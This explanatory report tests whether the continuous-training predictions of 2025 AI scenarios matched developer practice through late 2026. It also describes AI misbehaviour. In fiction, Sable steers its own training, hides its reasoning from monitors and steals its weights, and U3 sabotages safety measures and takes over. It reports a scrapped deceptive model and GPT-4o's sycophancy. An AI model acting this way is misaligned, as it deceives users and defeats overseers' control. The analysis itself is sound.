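# Did AI Developers Train Their Models Without Pause? The Continuous-Training Predictions of 2025 AI Scenarios Checked Against Practice

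## How models are trained, and four meanings of "continuous training"

Continuous training means continuing to train an AI model after putting it to use. Developers of large language models (the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents) have mostly finished training a model before putting it to use. Several AI scenarios from 2025 predicted that this separation between training and use would disappear inside the leading companies. The best known, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes a fictional company that updates its agent's weights every day from January 2027. Whether real developers were heading that way by early December 2026 depends heavily on what "continuous" means. People use the word for practices ranging from releasing a new version every few months to building an agent that changes itself while it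 works.

### From first training to use

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strengths of these connections are the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes a mistake in training. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, which together determine what it does with any input.

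*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six models. Their training is convenient to follow from start to finish because the team also released the data, the training logs and 380 checkpoints, each a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training. The largest model has about 375 billion weights, and its final checkpoint fills 758 gigabytes.

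That model began with pretraining, in which it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific papers. This stage used most of the computing power. The team then trained the model in the same way on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including records of agents at work. Over these two stages, the team also lengthened the training passages from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

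Post-training came next, and for this model it began with reinforcement learning (RL). The K2 Team trained a separate copy of the latest checkpoint for each of five domains, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. In each attempt, the model acted in an environment, such as a search engine or a conversation with a simulated user, and an automatic verifier scored the outcome. The record of one attempt is called a rollout. The training algorithm then changed the weights to make successful behavior more likely. ChatGPT's post-training has the same core. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses, and updating it to make highly rated responses more likely. The K2 Team merged its five copies into one model in a few minutes, then finished with a round of training on demonstrations. Post-training took 13.3 days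 of running time in total, including 4.7 days of RL.

Each stage started from the previous stage's checkpoint. The difference between "a new model" and "the old model with more training" is therefore a matter of degree, and the name a company chooses is little help in telling them apart.

After release, the weights stop changing. Running a model only reads them, and a thousand copies can use the same file at once. Earlier parts of a conversation affect later parts because the model takes the whole text so far as its input, but the conversation doesn't change the weights. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this freezing to the cost and complexity of continual updates. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating is the loss of certification. Between release and retirement, a model accumulates benchmark results, a red-team review (testing by people who try to make it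 misbehave), integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off. These documents all refer to one particular set of weights, so if an operator changes the weights, the documents no longer describe the model that is running.

### Four practices under one name

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, meaning a language model with software around it that lets it run commands and edit files. On Monday, one copy takes on a bug in the billing program that leaves invoices from the last day of the month out of the monthly total. The agent tries two wrong fixes before it finds a date comparison that reads "before" where it should read "on or before". It also discovers a quirk of this company's billing tests, which report success without checking anything unless a certain setting is used. The agent fixes the bug and the copy shuts down. On Tuesday, a new copy gets a similar bug in the payroll program,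 whose tests have the same quirk. How much of what the first copy learned is in the new copy's weights depends on how the developer trains the model.

| | What changes the weights | How often | From what data | Is the copy at work fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive versions | The developer trains a checkpoint further, tests it and swaps it in | Every few weeks or months | Whatever the developer gathers, sometimes including user feedback | Yes, until the next version |
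| Unbroken RL | One RL run on one line of weights, with no planned end | Constantly in the training cluster; recent checkpoints go to work perhaps daily | Mainly rollouts on training tasks | Yes, between swaps |
| Training on live use | A training loop that scores records of real work | Every few hours or days | The deployed model's work and its users' reactions | Yes, between swaps |
| Learning on the job | The running agent's own learning process | During a task or soon after it | That agent's own experience | No |

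If continuous training means releasing successive versions, the Tuesday copy has learned nothing from Monday's work. It runs from the same file as the Monday copy, starts the payroll bug cold, and may well rely on the empty tests. A version released in the new year might handle such bugs better, but Monday's work will have contributed only if somebody chose to collect it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. The April 2025 update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward, so data from live use can enter this slower process too. That update also made the model sycophantic (too eager to please), and OpenAI restored the previous version in around 24 hours, which was possible because that version still existed as a fixed file.

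Unbroken RL gives the Tuesday copy newer weights but probably no memory of the invoices. While Monday's checkpoint works in the billing program, the training cluster generates rollouts on practice tasks and uses them to update a newer version of the same model. (Some rollouts come from a slightly older checkpoint than the one in training, because long attempts take time to finish.) On Tuesday the company loads the latest checkpoint, which may be slightly better at date bugs in general. It hasn't been trained on the peculiar setting unless an engineer turned Monday's job into a training task. An agent's weights can therefore change every day without being influenced by that day's real work, so a claim of "daily updates" alone doesn't establish whether the agent learns from its work. *K2-Horizon* shows the ordinary alternative, in which RL runs for some days and then ends.

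With training on live use, Monday's session does become training data. The system records what the agent did and how the engineer reacted, for instance by keeping the patch or sending an irritated reply. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer this way. It turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs tests and deploys the new checkpoint. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the whole cycle takes about five hours. The Tuesday copy has therefore had some training on the billing bug, but one session has very little effect among the billions of tokens in a cycle. Knowledge of how one team works is the kind most likely to be lost. The copy might be slightly more inclined to check a date comparison, but it would be surprising if it could name the setting.

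With learning on the job, the Monday copy changes its own weights as a result of the repair and keeps the change, so by lunchtime it is a different model. If the company keeps that copy running, on Tuesday it can go straight to the setting without a reminder. The company's other copies don't get the change unless someone spreads it to them, and a hundred copies on a hundred jobs would become a hundred different models. People tend to have this ability in mind when they compare models unfavorably with human employees. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to general intelligence, and that Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agrees.

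Research systems have come close to it. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, built a service that updates a deployed agent's weights from a stream of situations, each of which the agent meets only once. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights by reasoning, without a training algorithm. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. This second system still falls short of the Monday agent, because the model doing the editing stayed fixed during each session and worked from graded practice problems, not from a job.

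The four practices can overlap, since a company could mix live sessions into an unbroken RL run. For safety testing, they differ most in how long a test result stays valid. A developer can test a fixed checkpoint and rely on the result while that checkpoint is in service, whether for three months or, at Cursor, for five hours. An agent that learns on the job keeps changing, so its developer would have to retest it repeatedly or limit how far it can change.

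### Changed weights and stored notes

Suppose the Monday agent writes two lines to a file before shutting down: the tests need this setting, and for month-end bugs check the date comparisons first. Tuesday's copy has exactly the same weights, but its software puts the file into its input at the start, and it finds the payroll bug in minutes. In the everyday sense, the system as a whole has learned. If somebody deletes the file, Tuesday's copy has to work out both things again.

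*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks by the CLE Team, expresses the difference in symbols. Let θₙ be the weights after n learning updates, sₙ everything the agent stores outside the weights, and eₙ the experience available for learning. An update U then has the general form

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

and for an agent that only takes notes it reduces to

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁).

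Every kind of continuous training changes θ, while the note changes only s. Some products already change only s. The CLE Team points to the memory and skill files in Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork and OpenAI's agent Codex.

Notes sometimes work better than training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) gave a small open model 22 bug reports from a single code repository, one after another, and scored it on each bug before it could learn from that bug. With neither notes nor training, the model succeeded in 13.4% of attempts. RL updates to a small set of added weights raised that to 21.8%. With frozen weights and records of earlier attempts in its input, the model reached 39.4%, and the best combination of the two methods reached 39.9%. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shares its name with the most ambitious kind of continuous training, but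 its agent used an external memory to solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks with no change to its weights. An agent's improvement over time is therefore weak evidence that anyone has trained it further.

Some evidence favors weight updates over notes. On an adversarial task, Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates carried over to later situations better than experience kept in the input, and with less forgetting. Notes also take up limited space in the input and add computation whenever the model reads them. They can also be applied to the wrong task. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a shared memory that supplies a repair rule learned from boundary bugs during unrelated sorting tasks. On database problems, Mirtaheri and colleagues found that the model with retained experience increasingly submitted answers without querying the database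 first. Adding RL restored much of the checking. Weight updates take up no room in the input, but they take more computation to make, and an update that helps with one task can harm another.

### What public evidence can show

Outsiders have four main kinds of evidence about how companies train. Release dates show when a company replaced a public model, so they are useful for judging successive versions, but they give only a minimum count of changes. OpenAI admitted that it did not proactively announce its sycophantic April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes said too little about what it had changed. Release dates also don't show whether a new model builds on earlier weights or comes from a fresh pretraining run.

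System cards, in which developers describe their safety testing of a new model, concern one model around its launch. They may include some of its training history, but they are a poor guide to what the company trains afterward. Technical reports give more detail. The logs and checkpoints of *K2-Horizon* let an outsider reconstruct when each stage started and stopped, though few developers of the strongest models publish anything comparable. Company statements can reveal practices that release dates would not, such as Cursor's five-hour cycle, but the company chooses what to disclose and outsiders usually can't check it.

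None of these sources reveals internal training runs that companies have chosen not to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed, especially those that companies use only internally. The agent with daily updates in *AI 2027* is such a system, since its fictional maker decides not to release it publicly. A real company that secretly trained an internal agent every night could leave the same public record as one that trained in separate blocks and released a new version every two months.

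## What the 2025 scenarios predicted

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month, and dates both its training methods and its agents' abilities. Kokotajlo and his co-authors said their goal was predictive accuracy. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can) to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The dates below therefore come from one scenario that runs a little faster than those median estimates.

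### Frequent updates in 2025 and 2026

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025. The model is good at many things, especially helping with AI research. *AI 2027* calls "finishes training" a bit of a misnomer by this point, because the company keeps replacing its models with newer versions that have trained on more data or been partially retrained to fix a weakness. A footnote gives two examples. If a model is much better at Python than at obscure programming languages, OpenBrain generates practice data in those languages. The company also develops a curriculum that teaches the model to use the messaging program Slack, so that it fits better into office work.

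In both examples, someone chooses an improvement, prepares data and trains a new version to replace the old one. Training successive versions this way was already common when the scenario came out. OpenAI was then nearing the end of a year in which it gave GPT-4o five major updates. The late-2025 claim therefore predicted little more than the continuation of an existing practice.

The 2026 entries describe the same practice. Early in the year, OpenBrain keeps deploying an "iteratively improving" Agent-1 to its own researchers and releases it to the public once several competitors have matched its older model, Agent-0. Late in the year, it releases Agent-1-mini, which is ten times cheaper than Agent-1. The story names few models, but the authors explain in another footnote that they expected releases more often than every eight months and left out the smaller ones for brevity.

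In the online discussion of the scenario, one of its authors wrote that an early version of Agent-2 already exists in late 2026, after training that took 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP).

### Daily updates from January 2027

The January 2027 entry in AI 2027 is titled "Agent-2 Never Finishes Learning". By then, OpenBrain has finished pretraining Agent-2 and is post-training it. OpenBrain generates large amounts of synthetic data (text and task records that AI systems produce) and filters them for quality. It also pays people to record themselves solving long tasks. AI 2027 estimates the cost at about $4 billion a year, based on 20,000 full-time workers at $100 an hour. OpenBrain also trains Agent-2 "almost continuously" with RL on a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks. Every day, it replaces the weights in use with the latest ones.

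Let θₙ be the weights on day n and Dₙ the training data that Agent-2 produces that day with those weights. The next day's weights are then

θₙ₊₁ = Train(θₙ, Dₙ)

and the process has no planned last day. This is unbroken RL. The data come from tasks and generated material that OpenBrain prepares for training, and nothing in the entry has the company score Agent-2's actual work for its researchers and train on that work the next day. The authors describe the model as "effectively" doing "online learning", with the second phrase in quotation marks. In machine learning, that term usually means updating a model as each new example arrives, so a daily batch is a looser version of it.

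In March 2027, three huge datacenters full of Agent-2 copies produce synthetic data day and night while two others update the weights. If the five are of similar size, more of the training compute goes to running the model than to updating its weights.

For the same month, the scenario describes a method for improving a model's weights called iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification means spending far more computing than usual on each task given to a model, M₀, for instance by letting it think for longer or running many copies side by side, and then keeping only the best answers. The resulting system, Amp(M₀), is slow. Distillation then trains a new model, M₁, to reach the same results quickly and with less computing. If M₁ is better than M₀, the company can amplify M₁ and repeat the process. The Go program AlphaGo improved in this way, with a search through possible moves as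 the amplification step.

Early versions of the method had worked for years on mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. AI 2027 forecasts that in 2027 models will become good enough at judging less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a finished piece of work, for the method to work there too. Without that advance, OpenBrain could still train every day, but mostly on tasks with checkable answers.

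OpenBrain calls the system with these improvements Agent-3. By June 2027, copies of Agent-3 have made algorithmic progress ten times faster, while the supply of computing grows at its normal rate and has become the bottleneck. The company therefore decides against new giant training runs and uses its computing for "near-continuous" additional RL. AI 2027 doesn't explain why the bottleneck leads to this decision, but its figures suggest a reason. It estimates that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 150 days in the datacenters that OpenBrain is building in late 2025. At ten times the normal pace, 150 days bring about four years of normal algorithmic progress, so a model begun in June would be badly out of date when it was ready. Larger datacenters would shorten the run without removing the problem. RL on an existing model can take in at least some improvements as they arrive.

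Agent-4 appears in September 2027. It starts as a copy of Agent-3 and goes through what "AI 2027" calls a "gigantic and sophisticated online training regime". The regime mixes skill training with alignment training, which is meant to give the model the goals and rules its developer intends. In the story, the alignment training fails and Agent-4's goals drift. Groups of copies that work together as virtual corporations attempt long tasks, while other copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 grade them. Most of the tasks are simulations, but some are real AI research, and to that extent Agent-4 also trains on live use. This is the clearest case of that practice in the scenario, although it is described in only half a sentence.

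In the story, the agents never clearly learn on the job. From March 2027, they have a long-term memory made of vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written notes, and agents working for the same person or company can share parts of it. But each copy's memory is a detachable module. Researchers can wipe it and then give the copy the same problem again to see whether its answer changes. The memory is therefore separate from the model's weights, like a file of notes, though much harder for people to read.

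### What stays discrete in the story

Even OpenBrain doesn't have a single model that grows without a break. Agent-3 has a new way of reasoning and a new kind of memory, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether it grows out of Agent-2's weights. Agent-4 starts from a copy of Agent-3, which looks like the clearest case of continuity. But a footnote mentions a new architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts) that takes a large share of the company's computers around three weeks to train, and weights from one architecture don't simply carry over to another. Agent-4 could therefore be Agent-3 with more training, or the product of a separate three-week run.

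The safety testing in AI 2027 is also hard to reconcile with daily updates. In the April 2027 entry, researchers learn Agent-3's strengths and weaknesses "after months of testing". If its weights changed every day, two months of tests would have covered about sixty different models. OpenBrain might have frozen one version for testing, but AI 2027 doesn't mention this, and in the same entry Agent-3 fabricates data less often "as training goes on", so testing and training evidently overlap.

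OpenBrain also keeps its best models from the public. It withholds Agent-2 because the model has dangerous abilities and because the company wants to focus on its own research. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that continued post-training is still bringing large gains, so OpenBrain has no particular reason to release a product at that point, and that a few months often pass between internal results and a release anyway. Continuous training can therefore become a reason to delay a release, since a better version is always on its way. OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house too, but in July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a smaller model distilled from Agent-3, which it gives to outside evaluators a week before launch.

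Fixed copies also matter to the plot. Chinese agents steal Agent-2 in February 2027 by taking one checkpoint of about 3 terabytes during a routine update. Their copy no longer receives OpenBrain's daily training, and by August a Chinese company has done its own post-training on it. When Agent-4 alarms OpenBrain's safety team, the team wants to shelve it and bring back Agent-3, which is possible only because the older weights were kept.

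AI 2027 calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because that part could extend straight-line trends in computing, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI systems in the story speed up AI research and push progress above those trends, which AI 2027 considers much harder to predict. During 2027, OpenBrain's agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. AI 2027 says this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

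The daily updates begin in the first month after that boundary, but they don't depend on faster research as much as the later claims do. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can replace a model's weights within a day with existing methods. The June decision to give up giant runs makes sense mainly if research has already sped up a great deal, so a delay in that acceleration would delay the decision too.

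### Sable and U3

In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI whose weights change far fewer times. Sable belongs to a fictional company called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Galvanic completes Sable's training, then runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models) to work on hard mathematical problems. The next morning, engineers use gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, to reinforce the thinking that produced the solutions. Days later, Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers.

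The plot depends on that one morning's update. AI in Context quotes the relevant passage in notes comparing its video version of the story with the book. Sable knows that Galvanic will do more gradient descent "tomorrow" based on its answers. So while solving some of the problems, it repeats the thoughts it wants its future copies to have, so that the update will strengthen them along with the mathematics. In ordinary RL terms, the night is a huge batch of rollouts followed by one round of training.

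It is less certain whether Sable's weights change during the night. Sable has a long-term memory, and after an hour it reasons in a new internal language that Galvanic's monitoring can't reliably follow. In a LessWrong discussion of the book, one critic read this passage as Sable editing itself during training to become a better reasoner. It fits the plot better if Sable's thoughts and memories change while its weights stay fixed until morning, because an AI that could rewrite its own weights at will would have little need to sneak a message into the next day's training.

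After its release, Sable steals its own weights, an eight-terabyte file, and a central copy starts running continuously on chips outside Galvanic's control. Sable does not train this copy further, because more gradient descent would change its goals. It does replace the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, shortly before Galvanic releases that model to the public. Sable does not understand its own workings well enough to write an improved version of itself until three years after it leaves the laboratory. The danger in the book therefore requires only a single round of training after a long run, and for years afterward the developer's training schedule hardly affects the central copy's weights.

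In the book's online supplement, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they wanted an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a critical review of the book, explains that the slow pace was meant to show that the core argument doesn't require rapid self-improvement. In the video version, Sable fine-tunes its own weights, a change that AI in Context made partly for simplicity and partly to bring the story closer to current AI systems. Neither version gives any dates. According to SuperSummary, Yudkowsky and Soares offer the book's technical details as illustrations and only its ending, human defeat, as a prediction.

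*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes an AI called U3 that becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its creators' infrastructure and sabotages their safety measures. It then spreads to rival nations and independent rogue networks, and defeats humanity with an engineered war and biological weapons. Once U3 controls the infrastructure, the developer's plans for training it matter little, and the developer can't reach the copies on rogue networks at all. The story is therefore more useful for thinking about how a takeover might unfold than for checking how companies train their models.

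### An early objection to Agent-2

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared on LessWrong, one commenter wrote that their expectations diverged from the forecast at the January 2027 entry. They accepted that AI companies might be on course to automate AI research by early 2027, but argued that a system with Agent-2's training "won't be capable of the things listed". In the scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, and it matches a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff at deciding what to study. With its help, the company's algorithmic progress runs at three times the normal pace.

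The same commenter had milder doubts about 2026, and the replies focused on those. People argued about how quickly AI companies' revenue was growing and how much a model like Agent-1 would speed up research. None of the replies defended the training recipe.

Another commenter gave a more specific reason for caution. The story relies on large gains from RL arriving soon. But people outside the companies who had reproduced this kind of training had applied only one iteration of it to a pretrained model. They could not say what would happen with far more of it, or which input would run short first. The commenter thought the leading companies might have unpublished grounds for optimism, and expected useful public data within a few months to a year.

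These objections concern what the training can achieve. The January entry also makes a separate prediction about how often the weights change. A company might update its agent every day and still have something much weaker than Agent-2, or it might reach Agent-2's abilities by training in separate blocks. An agent's research ability in January 2027 would therefore neither confirm nor refute the prediction of daily updates.

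### Claims with dates

The table lists the claims in *AI 2027* about training schedules and the kind of public evidence that could confirm or refute each one. Half of the claims are predictions for December 2026 or earlier, and all but one of those are about successive model versions.

| Date in the story | Claim | Practice | Evidence that could settle it | Due by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
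| Late 2025 | A leading company frequently updates its models with more data or partial retraining | Successive versions | Release notes; company statements about internal models | Yes |
| Early 2026 | The company's own researchers use an improving series of versions of one model | Successive versions | System cards; company statements | Yes |
| 2026 | The company releases models more often than every eight months | Successive versions | Release dates | Yes |
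| Late 2026 | The company releases a model ten times cheaper than its earlier flagship | Successive versions | Prices and release dates | Yes |
| Late 2026 | An early version of the next major model exists after 10²⁸ FLOP of training | None (size of a training run) | Company figures; outside estimates of computing | Yes |
| January 2027 | The company updates an agent's weights every day, using data the agent produced the day before | Unbroken RL | A company statement or a leak | No |
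| March 2027 | More datacenters generate training data than update weights | Unbroken RL | Company figures on computing | No |
| June 2027 | The company chooses near-continuous RL over new giant training runs | Unbroken RL | Announcements of new pretraining runs, or of a decision to stop them | No |
| September 2027 | A new agent starts as a copy of the previous one and trains online, mostly in simulations | Unbroken RL | A technical report or company statement | No |
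| September 2027 | Some of that agent's training tasks are real AI research | Training on live use | A technical report or company statement | No |

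## How often developers replaced their models

Successive versions are the easiest kind of continuous training to check because every public release has a date. *AI 2027* predicted frequent updates by late 2025 and, for 2026, releases more often than every eight months. OpenAI and Anthropic both easily beat that pace, but neither came close to daily releases.

### Release dates

Most of the OpenAI dates below come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the period up to May 2026 and its *ChatGPT release notes* for the summer and fall. The table omits voice and image models, most small models, and updates that kept an old name.

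| Date | OpenAI release | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | GPT-4.5 | |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | 48 |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 113 |
| Mid-November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | about 97 |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 29 |
| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56 |
| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 28 |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 49 |
| By August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 | unknown |
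| September 3, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | unknown (133 since GPT-5.5) |
| September 22, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 19 |
| September 29, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 |
| October 26, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | 27 |
| Mid-November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | about 22 |

GPT-5.2 came out a month after GPT-5.1, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, an Urdu edition of the changelog, dates GPT-5.5 to April. GPT-6.2 was on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, by November 18, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

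The 14 rows span about 629 days, with an average gap of 48 days. Releases also became more frequent. The three gaps before GPT-5.1 averaged 86 days, while the ten after it averaged 37. Some of that increase comes from OpenAI selling more models side by side, since Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna differ in price and strength and don't replace one another. But even GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 in between, were released 133 days apart, well short of eight months.

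Anthropic's main releases came about every three months in 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, Mythos Preview in April, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. Two more releases came within a week in September, Opus 5.5 on the 22nd and Sonnet 5.5 on the 28th (Last Week in AI, 2026). Fable 5.2 was out by mid-November.

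### Three versions of Sol

OpenAI's Sol line has the shortest gap in the table. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 Sol in mid-November. It replaced Sol twice in about 56 days, or once every 28 days on average. A company that updated its model daily, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, would have replaced it about 56 times in the same period.

The changes between versions were also bigger than a day's training would normally produce. OpenAI reported that at low reasoning effort, the share of responses with a factual error fell from 11.4% to 7.7%. According to Last Week in AI, OpenAI also said that GPT-6.1 Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra on coding and professional work at a fifth of the token price.

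The seven-day gap before GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't show how long the model took to make, because OpenAI develops versions in parallel, and two that each spent months in development can come out a week apart. "We work on multiple iterations of models at a time," the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo told Axios when GPT-5.2 came out, as quoted in *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*. OpenAI presented GPT-6.1 Sol at DevDay, its developer conference, so the conference schedule probably influenced the release date.

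Release dates can also miss a version. OpenAI never launched GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company scrapped it after internal testers found that it was more deceptive and tended to go ahead without asking permission. The public releases skip from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, and without that report outsiders could only have guessed why.

### One base model, several releases

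Pretraining produces a base model, the checkpoint from which post-training starts, and a company can post-train the same base model many times. After releasing one version, the company can start the next from the base model again, using better tasks and rewards, which discards the effects of the earlier post-training. Or it can continue training the released weights, which carries over those effects, including any unwanted behaviors. The public sees a new model either way, but only the second method resembles the continuous training in *AI 2027*.

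In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures, the group behind the scenario, judged that OpenAI had probably made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by training a single base model further in different ways. It counted this in favor of its remark that "finishes training" had become a misnomer. In a footnote, it conceded that this is a common guess among outsiders that OpenAI hasn't confirmed. The footnote relies mainly on a quoted claim that OpenAI's leading researchers had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a new, broadly deployed frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. That claim could be true despite GPT-4.5, which OpenAI described as its largest model yet but released as a research preview, at first only to Pro subscribers. It could also be true if a smaller pretraining run produced GPT-5.

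Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 fit the guess but don't prove it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, according to a Chinese report, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). Models built on the same base should have nearly the same loss, as these three do. However, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post by thezvi (2026), points out that the loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Separate pretraining runs can evidently produce nearly the same loss, since GPT-4 and GPT-4o have similar losses but split text into tokens differently, which makes a shared base very unlikely.

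Knowledge cutoffs, the dates at which a model's training data end, don't show whether a release has a new base model either. In January 2025 OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 in an ordinary update, so a company can evidently teach an existing model about later events by training it further. GPT-5.2's cutoff of August 2025, given in a copy of OpenAI's announcement on devicebase, therefore doesn't establish that it has a new base model.

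OpenAI split its coding models from its main line and later merged the two. GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025, was a variant of GPT-5 for agentic coding. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model to combine its "Codex + GPT-5 training stacks", and GPT-5.4 then incorporated that model's coding abilities. But a training stack is a set of methods and software, so OpenAI may have combined those and trained the weights from scratch.

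### New weights under an old name

A model's name doesn't reliably show whether its weights have changed. OpenAI gave o3-pro a new name in June 2025, although it uses the same underlying model as o3 and thinks for longer. More often, the weights change under the same name. OpenAI's changelog lists updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. OpenAI wrote in the August 2024 entry that it was constantly improving the model by adding good data, removing bad data and trying new research methods. It also said it couldn't yet explain exactly how the model's responses had changed.

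The practice continued with later models. OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant in October 2025 after training it to recognize signs of distress. It updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March (13 days after its launch), and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. In August, it updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's chat mode but not in its Work and Codex modes, so for a while one name seems to have covered two versions at once.

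Some of these entries also involve no training, which makes versions harder to count. In May 2025, OpenAI "improved" GPT-4o by rewriting its system instructions, the text that the model receives before each conversation. In January 2026, it changed GPT-5.2 Instant's personality the same way. It also adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons by default, shortened one setting by mistake, and restored it in February. Users would have noticed a difference each time, though the model's weights could have stayed the same.

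Developers who build on OpenAI's models can avoid some of these changes by using a dated model, which stays fixed. OpenAI first put the March 2025 version of GPT-4o into a developer feed that always points to the newest snapshot, and said it would later offer the same improvements in a dated model. In the story, Agent-2's users inside OpenBrain can't choose a fixed version.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

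The best-documented of these updates is the one that OpenAI withdrew. In its changelog entry for April 25, 2025, OpenAI told users that GPT-4o would choose better moments to save memories, solve science and mathematics problems better, and be "more proactive" in conversation. Four days later, it announced that it had restored the previous version because the new one was too agreeable.

OpenAI then published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, explained that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change looked helpful when OpenAI tested it alone, but together they seem to have made the model more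 sycophantic. OpenAI mainly suspected the extra reward from users' ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran its usual automatic evaluations and safety tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, and tried it on a small group of users. The scores looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, so there were no scores to support their concern, and the company launched the update based on the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision.

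OpenAI watched how people used the model for two days after the launch. Based on what it saw, it changed the system instructions as a stopgap on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old weights on Monday. It also promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the other scores were good.

A smaller and faster case came in June, when OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automatic monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was only supposed to improve the length of the model's answers.

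In both cases, the company could compare one new version with one old one, which would be harder with daily updates. By the Sunday when OpenAI acted on GPT-4o, a company that updated its model daily, as OpenBrain does, would have deployed two more sets of weights. It would have to work out which day's training caused the problem and how far to roll back, and it might lose several days of useful training along with the bad update. Daily updating is still possible, but the automatic tests would have to catch what OpenAI's human testers noticed and couldn't measure.

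### Models that stay inside the company

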